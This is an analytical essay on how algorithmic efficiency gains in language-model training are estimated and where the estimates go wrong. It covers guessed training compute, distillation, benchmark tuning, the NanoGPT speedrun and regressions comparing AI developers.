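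Ho and colleagues had tried a very similar method in an appendix and found a median of about 10x, with a range of 2x to 400x. They trusted it less than their main estimate and gave an example of how it can go wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A careless analyst could read this as a fivefold gain in a month, which compounds to more than a 200-million-fold gain in a year. Scher replied that the main 6x estimate relies on just twelve models to find k, which is a fair criticism but doesn't make the 60x estimate more reliable.

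Catch-up progress is also a different quantity from progress at the frontier. Suppose a small company matches GPT-4 with a tenth of the compute, using methods that OpenAI found two years earlier and never published. Outsiders would see a tenfold fall in the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level, even if the best private methods hadn't improved. The small company also had the advantage of knowing that the goal was possible, and it may have trained on GPT-4's answers. Scher's range therefore describes how quickly capabilities spread to developers with less compute, and a developer at the frontier could be improving its own methods much more slowly.

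### Guessed training compute

All estimates that include recent closed models need a value for C, which the developers do not publish. Outsiders have to guess it and can rarely check their guesses. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

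机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a longer account in Chinese, gives Kaplan's explanation that algorithmic progress has been so fast in the past few years that it has dominated the growth in capabilities, and training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Dividing a model's performance by the compute of its final training run leaves out the experiments that led to the training recipe.

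Anthropic disclosed a ceiling rather than a set of figures. Kaplan said "most", so the largest models may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and some of the others used far less. Kaplan also didn't say how far off the public estimates were. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic clarified that the figure covers reinforcement learning and other later training as well as pretraining.

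Anthropic had a policy reason to publish this. California's and New York's frontier AI laws use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and since June 2026 Anthropic had wanted to lower it to 10^25. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. He acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see its rivals' figures, so the belief is weak evidence of a lead. The statement about its own compute is much more reliable, because Anthropic knows the number and disclosed a secret that McCandlish said had competitive value.

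A forum contributor's revision shows how an outside guess can go wrong. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the first models in its Opus 4 series. He inferred the size of the model partly from Anthropic's prices, using assumptions about its profit margins and how efficiently it runs its chips. That gave about 650 billion active parameters, and he assumed 120 training tokens for each one:

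C ≈ 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (120 × 6.5 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

After the disclosure, Nesov lowered the size to about 450 billion parameters and the ratio to 60 tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (60 × 4.5 × 10^11) ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP

The parameter count enters the compute calculation twice, so a 1.4x error in size becomes a 2.1x error in compute. The smaller size and the change in the ratio together lowered the guess by a factor of about four. The new figure is also a guess, which Nesov chose to fit under Anthropic's ceiling. It illustrates how uncertain these calculations are but doesn't establish how much compute Anthropic used.

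Overestimating a model's training compute can hide most of an algorithmic gain. In a hypothetical case, last year's method needed 10^27 FLOP to reach some capability, and a company now reaches it with 10^26. Outsiders who think the company used 5 × 10^26 would estimate a twofold efficiency gain instead of a tenfold one.

| | Compute needed last year | Compute for the new model | Gain in A |
|---|---|---|---|
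| Outsiders' estimate | 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2x |
| True values | 10^27 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10x |

The outsiders see that the new model is good but attribute most of the improvement to a large training run. If they know how efficient the best published methods are, they also understate the public gap by a factor of five.

The same mistake can inflate an estimate of catch-up progress. In Scher's data, GPT-4 is the first model to reach every threshold from 5 to 20 points. If the guess for its training compute is too high, the compute savings of every later model that matched it will look larger than they were. An overestimate for the newest model in a comparison makes progress look slower instead.

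### Errors in level and errors in rate

Even a large error in A need not distort its yearly growth. Let r be the factor by which outsiders overestimate a developer's compute. Then:

estimated A = true A ÷ r

estimated growth in A = true growth × (r at the start ÷ r at the end)

If r is always 5, every estimate of A is five times too low, but the yearly growth rate is right because the two values of r cancel in the growth formula. A constant publication delay also makes estimates of A too low but leaves the yearly rate right, because the value outsiders see a year later is exactly a year newer. The next table shows an invented developer whose methods improve tenfold a year.

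| | True A | A if compute is always overestimated 5x | A if the overestimate grows from 1x to 5x | A if publication is always a year late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| After one year | 10 | 2 | 4.5 | 1 |
| After two years | 100 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Apparent gain per year | 10x | 10x | 4.5x | 10x |

In the fourth column, the overestimate grows fivefold over two years, so the estimated total gain is five times too small. The estimated annual gain is too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, so a true gain of 10x a year appears as 4.5x.

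There is some reason to think r has actually grown. It was close to 1 for GPT-3, whose compute outsiders could calculate, while the typical overestimates Kaplan described come from the period since then, when developers have been more secretive. But nobody has published the series of true and guessed values needed to calculate the trend, and a factor of five is only an illustration. The disclosure also concerns models from 2026, whereas the data behind the 6x and 60x estimates end in 2025, so multiplying either figure by 2.2 would be a mistake.

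Correcting only some of the guesses can create a new error. If an analyst lowers the compute guesses for the 2026 Claude models but not for older models, r falls suddenly and efficiency appears to jump in 2026, even if the older models' compute was overestimated just as much.

Other errors follow the same pattern, with a direction for the level and a condition under which the rate goes wrong.

| Source of error | Estimated efficiency is | Estimated rate is |
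|---|---|---|
| Private methods are missing | too low | too low if the public gap widens, too high if it narrows |
| Developers publish late | too low | too low while the delay lengthens |
| Outsiders overestimate the compute of closed models | too low | too low if the overestimate grows |
| Open models learn from closed ones | too high | too high if distillation spreads |
| Developers tune models to benchmarks | too high | too high if tuning increases |
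| Reinforcement learning gains are left out | too low | too low if those gains become larger |
| Reinforcement learning gains count but its compute does not | too high | too high if that compute grows |

These directions of error apply to estimates of how efficient the best methods are, including private ones. Some errors raise the estimates and others lower them, so they could partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

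### Missing methods and late publication

Ho and colleagues' 2024 analysis could include only models whose size and amount of training text were known, which ruled out GPT-4. The sample therefore became less representative of the frontier as companies grew more secretive. Experiments with public recipes also leave out private methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used such experiments to measure gains of 3.7x from model recipes and 12x from data between 2019 and 2025, at 10^19 FLOP.

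Estimates that leave out unpublished methods can overstate the rate of progress as well as understate it. Suppose private methods improve 3x in a year, while published methods go from 4x behind to 2x behind because a company such as DeepSeek publishes techniques that its rivals already had. Published methods then improve 6x, twice the private factor. Someone who looked only at papers would conclude that the frontier had sped up.

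Scher and the critic disagreed about how missing closed models affect the estimated catch-up rate. Scher noted that OpenAI's o1, which is absent from the data because there is no good estimate of its compute, would have reached Grok 3's level earlier and plausibly with less compute. Later savings would look smaller with o1 as the starting point, so its absence inflates the rate. The critic expected such omissions to usually make the rate too low. Omitting an efficient model can have either effect, exaggerating progress if the model belongs at the start of the comparison and hiding it if the model belongs at the end.

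A change in publication delay distorts the measured rate of progress only temporarily, but it has a lasting effect on how far published methods trail the companies' own. Suppose that methods improve 4x a year and companies have always published at once, but over one year they all adopt a six-month embargo like DeepMind's. Outsiders see only six months' worth of new methods that year, a gain of 2x. If the embargo stays at six months, the measured rate returns to 4x the next year, but published methods remain six months behind. An estimate based on a short period that includes the transition would show a slowdown that did not happen inside the companies.

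### Distillation from closed models

Suppose a company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a closed model, and another developer distils it into an open model that reaches the same capability with 10^25 FLOP. This looks like a tenfold gain in efficiency, even if the second developer used ordinary training methods. Some of the gain may still come from algorithmic progress at the first company, because the closed model's answers carry over some of the benefit of that company's private data and methods. The open model can therefore perform better than published techniques alone would allow. An outsider who sees only the open model can't tell how much of its efficiency came from its own developers.

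Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate for this reason. When they included them, the rate fell slightly, from 6x to 5x, although distillation should make efficiency look better. The change is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. Including distilled models also let them add Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family to the three model families used to determine k, so the two calculations differ in that way too.

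Their test also depends on knowing which models to remove, and developers often do not disclose distillation. Ho and colleagues suggest that even OpenAI's o3 could have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Scher kept distilled models in, reasoning that developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones. This makes sense for forecasting how soon a capability will become cheap, but it makes the resulting number a worse guide to the efficiency of frontier developers' methods.

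### Benchmark tuning

Developers can raise a model's scores by training it on tasks that resemble popular benchmarks, and test questions can leak into training data by accident. Both make a model look more capable, and therefore more efficient, than it is.

Ho and colleagues looked for evidence that developers had tuned their models to benchmarks by comparing two groups of benchmarks from 2024 or later. The first group was nine benchmarks on which at least one major developer had reported a score, which gave companies a motive to do well, and the second was ten that no major developer had reported. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the first group. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of a similar size, with an average p-value of 0.22, so the test doesn't establish that tuning occurred.

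It doesn't rule out a meaningful effect either. With their average k of 0.168, a score that is 0.12 units too high makes a model look about twice as efficient:

e^(0.12/0.168) ≈ 2

If tuning added that much to every model's score, the yearly rate would not change, but if the whole increase appeared within one year, a true gain of 3x would look like 6x. Scher's index is probably more prone to this error than the ECI, because it gives heavy weight to recent benchmarks and to tasks in which a model uses software tools. Few developers trained for such tasks in 2023, so older models score badly on them however good their methods were.

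### Counting reinforcement learning

Estimates based on pretraining loss miss the gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses, but 机器之心 reports that their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

The omission matters more now than it did in 2023. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The 2024 estimate of about 3x a year doesn't include gains from this training. Later estimates are therefore higher partly because they define performance more broadly, and an analyst can't treat the whole difference as a speed-up in the same kind of progress.

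Capability scores include gains from training after pretraining, but compute estimates often omit the compute used for it. Scher's figures generally count pretraining alone. Scher believed that later training added less than 10% to the compute for the great majority of the models in the data, too little to change the result, but named Grok 4 as an exception. The error grows as companies use more compute for reinforcement learning. If a developer uses 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and the same amount again for reinforcement learning, an analyst who counts only the first makes the developer's methods look twice as efficient as they are.

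Reasoning models can also use more computation each time they answer, which training compute doesn't include. A developer can raise a model's score this way without improving its training methods. In Scher's comparison of the two Qwen models, the newer one produced about seven times as many tokens on the test, at a similar price per token. Scher estimated that running the test cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one, so the 11-fold reduction in training compute came with a roughly 11-fold increase in the cost of running the test.

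## Experiments that test how much known techniques explain

Researchers who train the models themselves know how much compute they used, so they don't have to estimate it. Gundlach and colleagues trained their own models for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Ho and colleagues' trend implies a 22,000-fold saving in compute, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as the gain from 2012 to 2023. They tried to find out which published techniques had produced it.

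### Removing techniques from a small model

Gundlach and colleagues began with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, about one fifty-thousandth the size of GPT-3. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative, retuned the learning rate and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | What the component does | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GeLU to SwiGLU | transforms the signals inside each layer | 1.17x |
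| Sinusoidal to rotary encoding | represents the order of the tokens | 1.44x |
| Normalising after each block to normalising before it | keeps the numbers in a stable range | 1.87x |
| One learning-rate schedule to another | sets how the size of the adjustments changes during training | under 1.05x |
| SGD to AdamW | turns errors into adjustments (the optimiser) | 1.67x |

When the team reverted four components at once (all but the optimiser), the modern version was only 1.33x more efficient, less than the 3.55x obtained by multiplying their separate gains. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7x, still below that product. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the components of a modern model suit one another, so replacing one with an older version reduces efficiency more than replacing them all together. A company that multiplied gains it had measured one at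 a time would overstate its advantage in the same way.

They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of recurrent network it replaced, and found a gain of 7.9x. Some improvements are hard to test in such small models, so they took estimates from other papers: 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3x for better data, and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying all of these gives about 76x, far short of 22,000x.

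### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, none larger than 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each type:

L − 1.9 = k × C^(−α)

L is the loss, 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no training can remove, and k and α are constants that they fitted separately for each type. They found α = 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows how the compute multiplier depends on C, the compute used for the LSTM:

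multiplier ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the transformer's advantage about 1.9 times larger. Their curves give an early transformer a 352x gain over an LSTM when extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. The Chinchilla correction multiplies that gain by 3.7 at this scale, and the methods whose benefit they treat as constant multiply it by another 2.6. The total gain is 3,360x, or about 2.1x a year.

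The switch to the transformer makes up 72% of this total on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues had credited it with about 20% of the gains in their data. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, published progress was very uneven, and much of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas came from running one old idea at ever larger scales.

However, the experiments stopped below 10^18 FLOP, and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls the extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude "heroic". To test how much the extrapolation matters, Gundlach and colleagues held the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed and changed the gap between the two values of α by 25% in either direction. The total ranged from 485x to 35,860x.

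### Why the remainder does not measure secrets

Dividing 22,000 by 3,360 leaves an unexplained factor of about 6.5. This factor is difficult to attribute to unpublished methods because the range above is so wide. If known techniques contributed 485x, the unexplained factor would be 45x, and if they contributed 35,860x, they would explain more than the whole gain.

Published methods could also explain the gap. The 3,360x includes nothing for better data or tokenisation, and it may include too little for mixture-of-experts models. It assumes these models reduce compute by 2x, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites an estimate of 7x at 10^22 FLOP, with the saving growing as compute increases. Using 7x would shrink the gap to less than 2x. The 22,000x could also be too high. Whitfill's correction for selection bias may reduce it by about a factor of ten,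 which would leave no gap to explain.

The data behind the 22,000x figure leave out GPT-4, so the remainder can't include a method that OpenAI first used in that model. The gap between public and private knowledge could therefore be large even if the remainder were zero. The remainder may still contain some secrets, because a company could have published a model's size and amount of training text but concealed a technique that lowered the loss.

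### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a fully public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and every record comes with its code. The main track starts from a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, classified the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026 (METR, 2026). Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

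That is about 6.5x a year, faster than most estimates for the whole field, but much of it was catching up, since most of the early records updated an old recipe. METR attributes 6.7x of the speedup to techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0x to adaptations of existing work and only 1.6x to ideas invented in the contest. The easier changes, which METR rated shallow or moderate, account for about 21x of the 31x, including a 30% speedup from adopting a newly released library.

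In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach therefore spreads the improvement over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets about 1.6x a year at fixed data, close to the rate the earlier experiments imply at around 10^18 FLOP. Allowing for better data and better use of it raises the figure to about 2.2x, although the details of GPT-2's training are uncertain. Nearly all of the contest's speedup came from using fewer operations rather than using the chips better, so most of it counts as algorithmic progress.

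The contest also suggests how much work a gain takes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates both suggested roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% of speedup, and that contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The public code omits those failures, so a company that knows which ideas failed would keep an advantage even if a complete recipe were published. AI agents may reduce the effort of repeating such work. In results from the AI company Prime Intellect, the best agent was Claude Fable 5, which took 8.7 days to close 82% of the gap between a baseline and the human record on a version of the contest that counts training steps. Its training data may have included some of the winning ideas.

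A frontier run uses roughly ten million times as much compute as a speedrun entry, and gains from the contest may not hold at that scale. Contributors can tune settings for one model size, one dataset and one target, and the contest's founder has warned that some innovations are unlikely to scale. Gundlach found slightly larger gains in the smaller models. The contest could also understate progress at the frontier, because a method that helps only in large runs would never set a record.

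### Are recent gains smaller than claimed?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that improvements to the core learning algorithm have been modest. Apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes puts them at less than 10x in total since 2018, or about 30% a year. Mixture-of-experts models contribute 2x or 3x of this, the older components that Gundlach and colleagues tested less than 1.5x, and newer tricks perhaps another 2x. At Amodei's 4x a year, seven years of progress would come to about 16,000x, which Byrnes finds impossible to reconcile with the list of known changes. (As a commenter pointed out, Amodei was estimating the current rate and did not say it had held for seven years.)

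Byrnes, who admits having no experience training language models, checked the argument against nanochat, a public project that matched GPT-2's performance for $73, compared with about $43,000 for OpenAI's original run. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving could consist of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from engineering and 8x from better data. Other splits would fit equally well. With this one, counting data as part of algorithmic progress raises the gain from 5x to 5 × 8 = 40x, or about 1.7x a year. Byrnes also leaves reinforcement learning out of the 10x, because it gives models new abilities and is hard to express as a reduction in pretraining compute.

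One critic replied that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six innovations, while the field had produced more than 40. The critic listed techniques from the open recipes of DeepSeek and Moonshot, including new forms of attention, better balancing of mixture-of-experts models and the Muon optimiser, which the critic estimated to give about 2x by itself. Gundlach answered that these fell outside the study's period, which ended in 2023. Byrnes accepted part of the criticism and raised the estimate from 3–5x to 10x.

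The critic also compared Gopher, DeepMind's 2021 model, with two families of open models from 2023. Gopher matched their scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, with roughly a tenth of the compute, and nothing in DeepMind's paper obviously explained why. The difference could reflect a tenfold private advantage. Byrnes thought the training data explained it equally well, because DeepMind had trained Gopher on about 20 times as much text from books. Private data would still contribute to the public gap, but a rival could not close that part of the gap by learning a better algorithm.

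Muon is the easiest of the critic's examples to check, because a speedrun contributor invented it in public in 2024 and many teams have since tested it. In *Muon* (2025), the optimiser reached a given loss with 48% to 52% of the compute that AdamW needed, which supports the claim of 2x. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) tuned AdamW more carefully and found that the advantage of the best new optimisers fell from 1.4x at 100 million parameters to 1.1x at 1.2 billion. A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), also measured about 1.1x for Muon at that size, but a modified version gave 1.2x to 1.3x, an advantage that grew with longer training.

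Poor tuning of the older method can make a new one look better than it is. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) tested a proposed refinement of Muon and found that tuning the standard version equally well removed about 90% of the reported gain at small scale. The remaining gain grew with model size. Moonshot used a version of Muon for Kimi K2, so at least one developer near the frontier considers it worthwhile, but published tests don't establish whether it saves 10% or half of the compute in the largest runs. Companies that have made the comparison at that scale know something important about Muon that outsiders don't, even though the method is public.

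### Who can find and check a scale-dependent method

The Chinchilla correction shows what an outsider with little compute could miss. Gundlach and colleagues give a formula for the compute it saves compared with OpenAI's earlier rule for choosing model size. At 10^20 FLOP the formula gives about 1.2x, a gain that a university team could easily mistake for noise or better tuning. At 10^24 FLOP it gives about 18x. (These values assume that developers would otherwise have followed the old rule exactly, which is unclear.)

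Small experiments can also overstate how well a technique works at scale. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A developer with enough chips can identify and discard these, while outsiders may see dozens of promising papers without being able to tell which methods will work in a frontier run.

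Barnett provides some evidence that discovering an innovation can take little compute. Of the 36 innovations in the catalogue, about half needed no more total compute than GPT-2's training run, and a similar share needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Nine used a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. The original transformer paper used only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, so a method whose benefit depends strongly on scale can still look good in small experiments.

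But Barnett could study only published innovations that Meta or DeepSeek had used. Barnett acknowledges that this misses proprietary work at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which often operate at the largest scales. If companies are more likely to keep methods secret when they need big experiments, the true share of innovations that an outsider could develop is below half. The figures also omit failed attempts and much of the later testing at scale. Even among published innovations, excluding those that used negligible compute, development compute grew by a factor of 2.53 a year.

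Methods whose advantage grows with scale are much harder for academics to discover than for rivals with similar resources. As Forethought argues, a larger advantage is easier to notice. Even a badly built transformer, for example, would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scales. Several companies with similar compute may therefore each find the same method, and none would gain a lead. A company that ran much larger experiments than everyone else could gain a lead, but only until its rivals had enough chips to find the method too.

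### How developers may calculate their own gains

The dependence on scale also affects companies' internal figures. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes what he considers a natural way for a developer to measure a year's progress. In his hypothetical example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It then uses the scaling curve for its 2025 methods to calculate how much compute those methods would have needed to match the 2026 model. If the answer is 10^26 FLOP, the new methods are about three times as efficient.

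In this comparison, the new methods benefit from the larger run. Davidson proposes a second calculation, in which the company trains a smaller model with its 2026 methods and only the 2025 amount of compute. In his example, the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this smaller model.

| Davidson's illustrative numbers | Compared at 2026 compute | Compared at 2025 compute |
|---|---|---|
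| Compute used with 2026 methods | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Compute needed with 2025 methods | 10^26 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Compute multiplier | about 3.3x | 2.5x |

Davidson has heard rumours of "10x/year efficiency gains" and guesses that companies calculate them the first way. If so, a real 10x gain at the new scale could be smaller at last year's scale and much smaller on a university's budget.

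Davidson expects the difference between the two calculations to be small when companies compare models only months apart, because compute grows little in that time. The choice of reference matters much more over longer periods. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with ever more compute but no new ideas. Their efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer, assuming a constant 2x advantage over it.

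A rumoured 10x improvement would also be relative to the company's own methods a year earlier, so it would not measure the gap between its methods and public ones, or its lead.

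## Statistical comparisons of efficiency between developers

If one developer has better methods than another, its models should score higher at the same training compute. Mertens and colleagues looked for such differences among 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They conclude that some companies have a "secret sauce", but that it matters mostly for small models. At the frontier, they attribute progress mainly to compute. This frontier result depends heavily on compute figures that are doubtful and, in at least one case, apparently wrong.

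### The regression

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, adjusted so that random guessing earns zero. Mertens and colleagues calculated each model's training compute, c, as six times its parameters times its training tokens, and fitted this equation, in which y is the score as a fraction:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

The left side is the logit of the score, which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The terms on the right break it down as follows.

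- β₀ is a constant that sets the overall level.
- β log₁₀(c) is the effect of compute. They estimate β at 0.789, so ten times the compute takes a model from 50% to 69%, or from 80% to 90%.
- δ is the shared progress. It has one value for each of three release periods, and every model from the same period gets the same value.
- ν is the developer effect. Ten large developers each have their own value, and the rest fall into three groups by the average compute of their models. The group with the smallest models is the baseline, with ν = 0.
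- ε is whatever remains for an individual model.

A developer effect can be converted into a compute multiplier. Adding ν to the right side does the same as multiplying c by some factor M, where β log₁₀(M) = ν. Therefore:

M = 10^(ν/β)

DeepSeek's coefficient is 0.282, so by this estimate its models score as well as those of a small developer with 10^(0.282/0.789) ≈ 2.3 times the compute.

Applying the same conversion to δ gives 7.5x for shared progress between the first period, which ends in September 2023, and the last, which begins in July 2024. Measured between the midpoints of the two periods, this is about 3.4x a year, close to Ho and colleagues' older estimate from pretraining loss. Oddly, the coefficient for the middle period already implies 7.8x, so the estimate shows no shared progress between the middle period and the last.

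### Differences between developers

The table shows the published coefficients (standard errors in brackets) and the multipliers they imply. The ranges are rough 95% intervals, calculated as if β were known exactly.

| Developer | Coefficient ν | Compute multiplier | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 (0.070) | 61x | 41x to 92x |
| Microsoft | 1.407 (0.086) | 60x | 37x to 99x |
| 01.AI | 1.071 (0.159) | 23x | 9x to 57x |
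| xAI | 0.890 (0.745) | 13x | 0.2x to 950x |
| OpenAI | 0.805 (0.692) | 10x | 0.2x to 550x |
| Anthropic | 0.740 (0.663) | 9x | 0.2x to 380x |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 (0.198) | 7x | 2x to 22x |
| Google | 0.627 (0.198) | 6x | 2x to 19x |
| Meta | 0.535 (0.278) | 5x | 1x to 23x |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2.3x | 0.6x to 8x |

The evidence for a secret sauce is strongest for Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese company 01.AI, which have all released the weights of many models. For the developers whose secrets matter most here, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the ranges of the estimates are so wide that the regression can't distinguish them from small developers or from one another. Mertens and colleagues normally required more than three models to estimate a separate effect for a company, but made an exception for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI because they were so prominent.

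The ranges would be even wider if they included the uncertainty in β, because β is in the exponent. Varying β by one standard error while holding Microsoft's coefficient fixed gives a range of 27x to about 230x.

The order also changes with the sample. Mertens and colleagues reran the regression on the 61 models from major developers with above-median compute. xAI ranks first in this sample, about 1.7x ahead of OpenAI, which is about 1.8x ahead of Anthropic. Microsoft ranks below all three. These ratios are the closest the paper comes to measuring a lead among frontier companies, and they are small enough that a twofold error in the compute estimates for one company could reverse the order.

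Models from the same company also differ in efficiency. After the regression accounts for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile is still 41x more efficient than one at the 10th. Some of this must reflect specialisation, since a model tuned for conversation may do poorly on an exam. Unplanned differences between training runs and errors in the data may also contribute.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a test of competition mathematics. Shared progress rose from 7.5x to 11x, and the spread within companies rose from 41x to 186x. The researchers suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. Compute was again the main factor at the frontier, though its share fell from 75% to 73%.

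### Small models and the frontier

A given company effect can be decisive for a small model but almost irrelevant to the growth of the largest ones. To show this, Mertens and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The first pair is the best model in the first period of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the best in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. The second pair is Google's Flan-UL2, the first model from a major developer to pass 15%, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which passed 15% with about a fiftieth of the compute. The table shows how much each term changed the logit.

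| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

For the small model, Nvidia's advantage over Google offsets more than half of the loss from using less compute. At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues estimate that compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, so a company effect of 10x or even 60x is small by comparison. They attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, and base their summary figure of 80 to 90% on these estimates.

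This comparison concerns growth over time, so it doesn't show that methods matter little between rivals in the same month. If two companies each train with 10^26 FLOP and one uses methods that are twice as efficient, the whole difference in their effective compute comes from those methods, even if both companies owe nearly all their progress since 2022 to larger training runs.

### Doubtful compute figures

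For 16 models, most of them large and closed, Mertens and colleagues used estimates of parameter and training token counts from LifeArchitect.ai. They acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain. The training compute estimate for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained the same model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the usual precision. If OpenAI achieved 40% of that speed, the run took about 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, so the figure in the regression is 7 to 32 times too high. Even 100,000 chips running at full speed for 165 days would have reached only a third of that figure.

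An error of this size would explain much of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency. The −1.3 in the table means that GPT-4.5 looks 44 times less efficient, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 70B does relative to Meta's. With the hardware-based figures and the same β, compute contributes between 1.7 and 2.3 of the 2.5-point rise in the logit, so it is still the largest factor but no longer accounts for more than the entire gain.

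The starting point is a bigger problem. Llama 2 70B is the best model in the first period, so GPT-4, a much stronger model that OpenAI released four months before Llama 2, in March 2023, must be missing from it. The 5,000-fold growth is therefore measured from an open model well behind the frontier to the largest closed model of 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts growth in the compute of the largest training runs at about 5x a year, or 13x over the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. Growth of 13x would raise the logit by about 0.9, not much more than the 0.7 from shared progress.

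To check whether their conclusion depended on the guesses, Mertens and colleagues left out every model that relied on LifeArchitect.ai. The best remaining model is DeepSeek's V3, and compute still appears to be the main factor, contributing 1.5 to the logit. However, they list V3's compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the formula gives when all 671 billion parameters are counted. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and counting only its active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 18 times less.

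With the lower figure, V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. At the same β, compute then accounts for about 0.5 of the total rise of 1.8 implied by the two models' scores, so most of the improvement would have come from better methods and data. (The paper gives a total of 2.5 for this comparison, which matches neither the scores nor the sum of its parts.) A proper correction would require recalculating the compute of every mixture-of-experts model and refitting the regression, which would also change β. Until someone does that, the check offers little support for the 80 to 90% figure.

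The same mistake would make DeepSeek look less efficient than it is. If it affected all of DeepSeek's models equally, correcting it would raise the company's multiplier from 2.3x to about 41x, and DeepSeek would no longer be at the bottom of the table. The correction is probably smaller, because DeepSeek's early models used all their parameters for every token.

### Data, teachers and borrowed models

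Mertens and colleagues note that a developer effect covers everything that raises a company's scores at a given level of compute. They list good datasets, fine-tuning, engineering and teacher models as possible components. Only some of these are methods a rival could copy from a description.

Much of Microsoft's 60x may come from training on text written by larger models. Its best-known small models, the Phi series, were trained partly on textbook-like passages and exercises generated by larger models, many of them OpenAI's. Such material is good preparation for an academic exam, and the regression doesn't count the compute used to train the models that wrote it. Part of Microsoft's apparent efficiency advantage could therefore come from OpenAI's compute.

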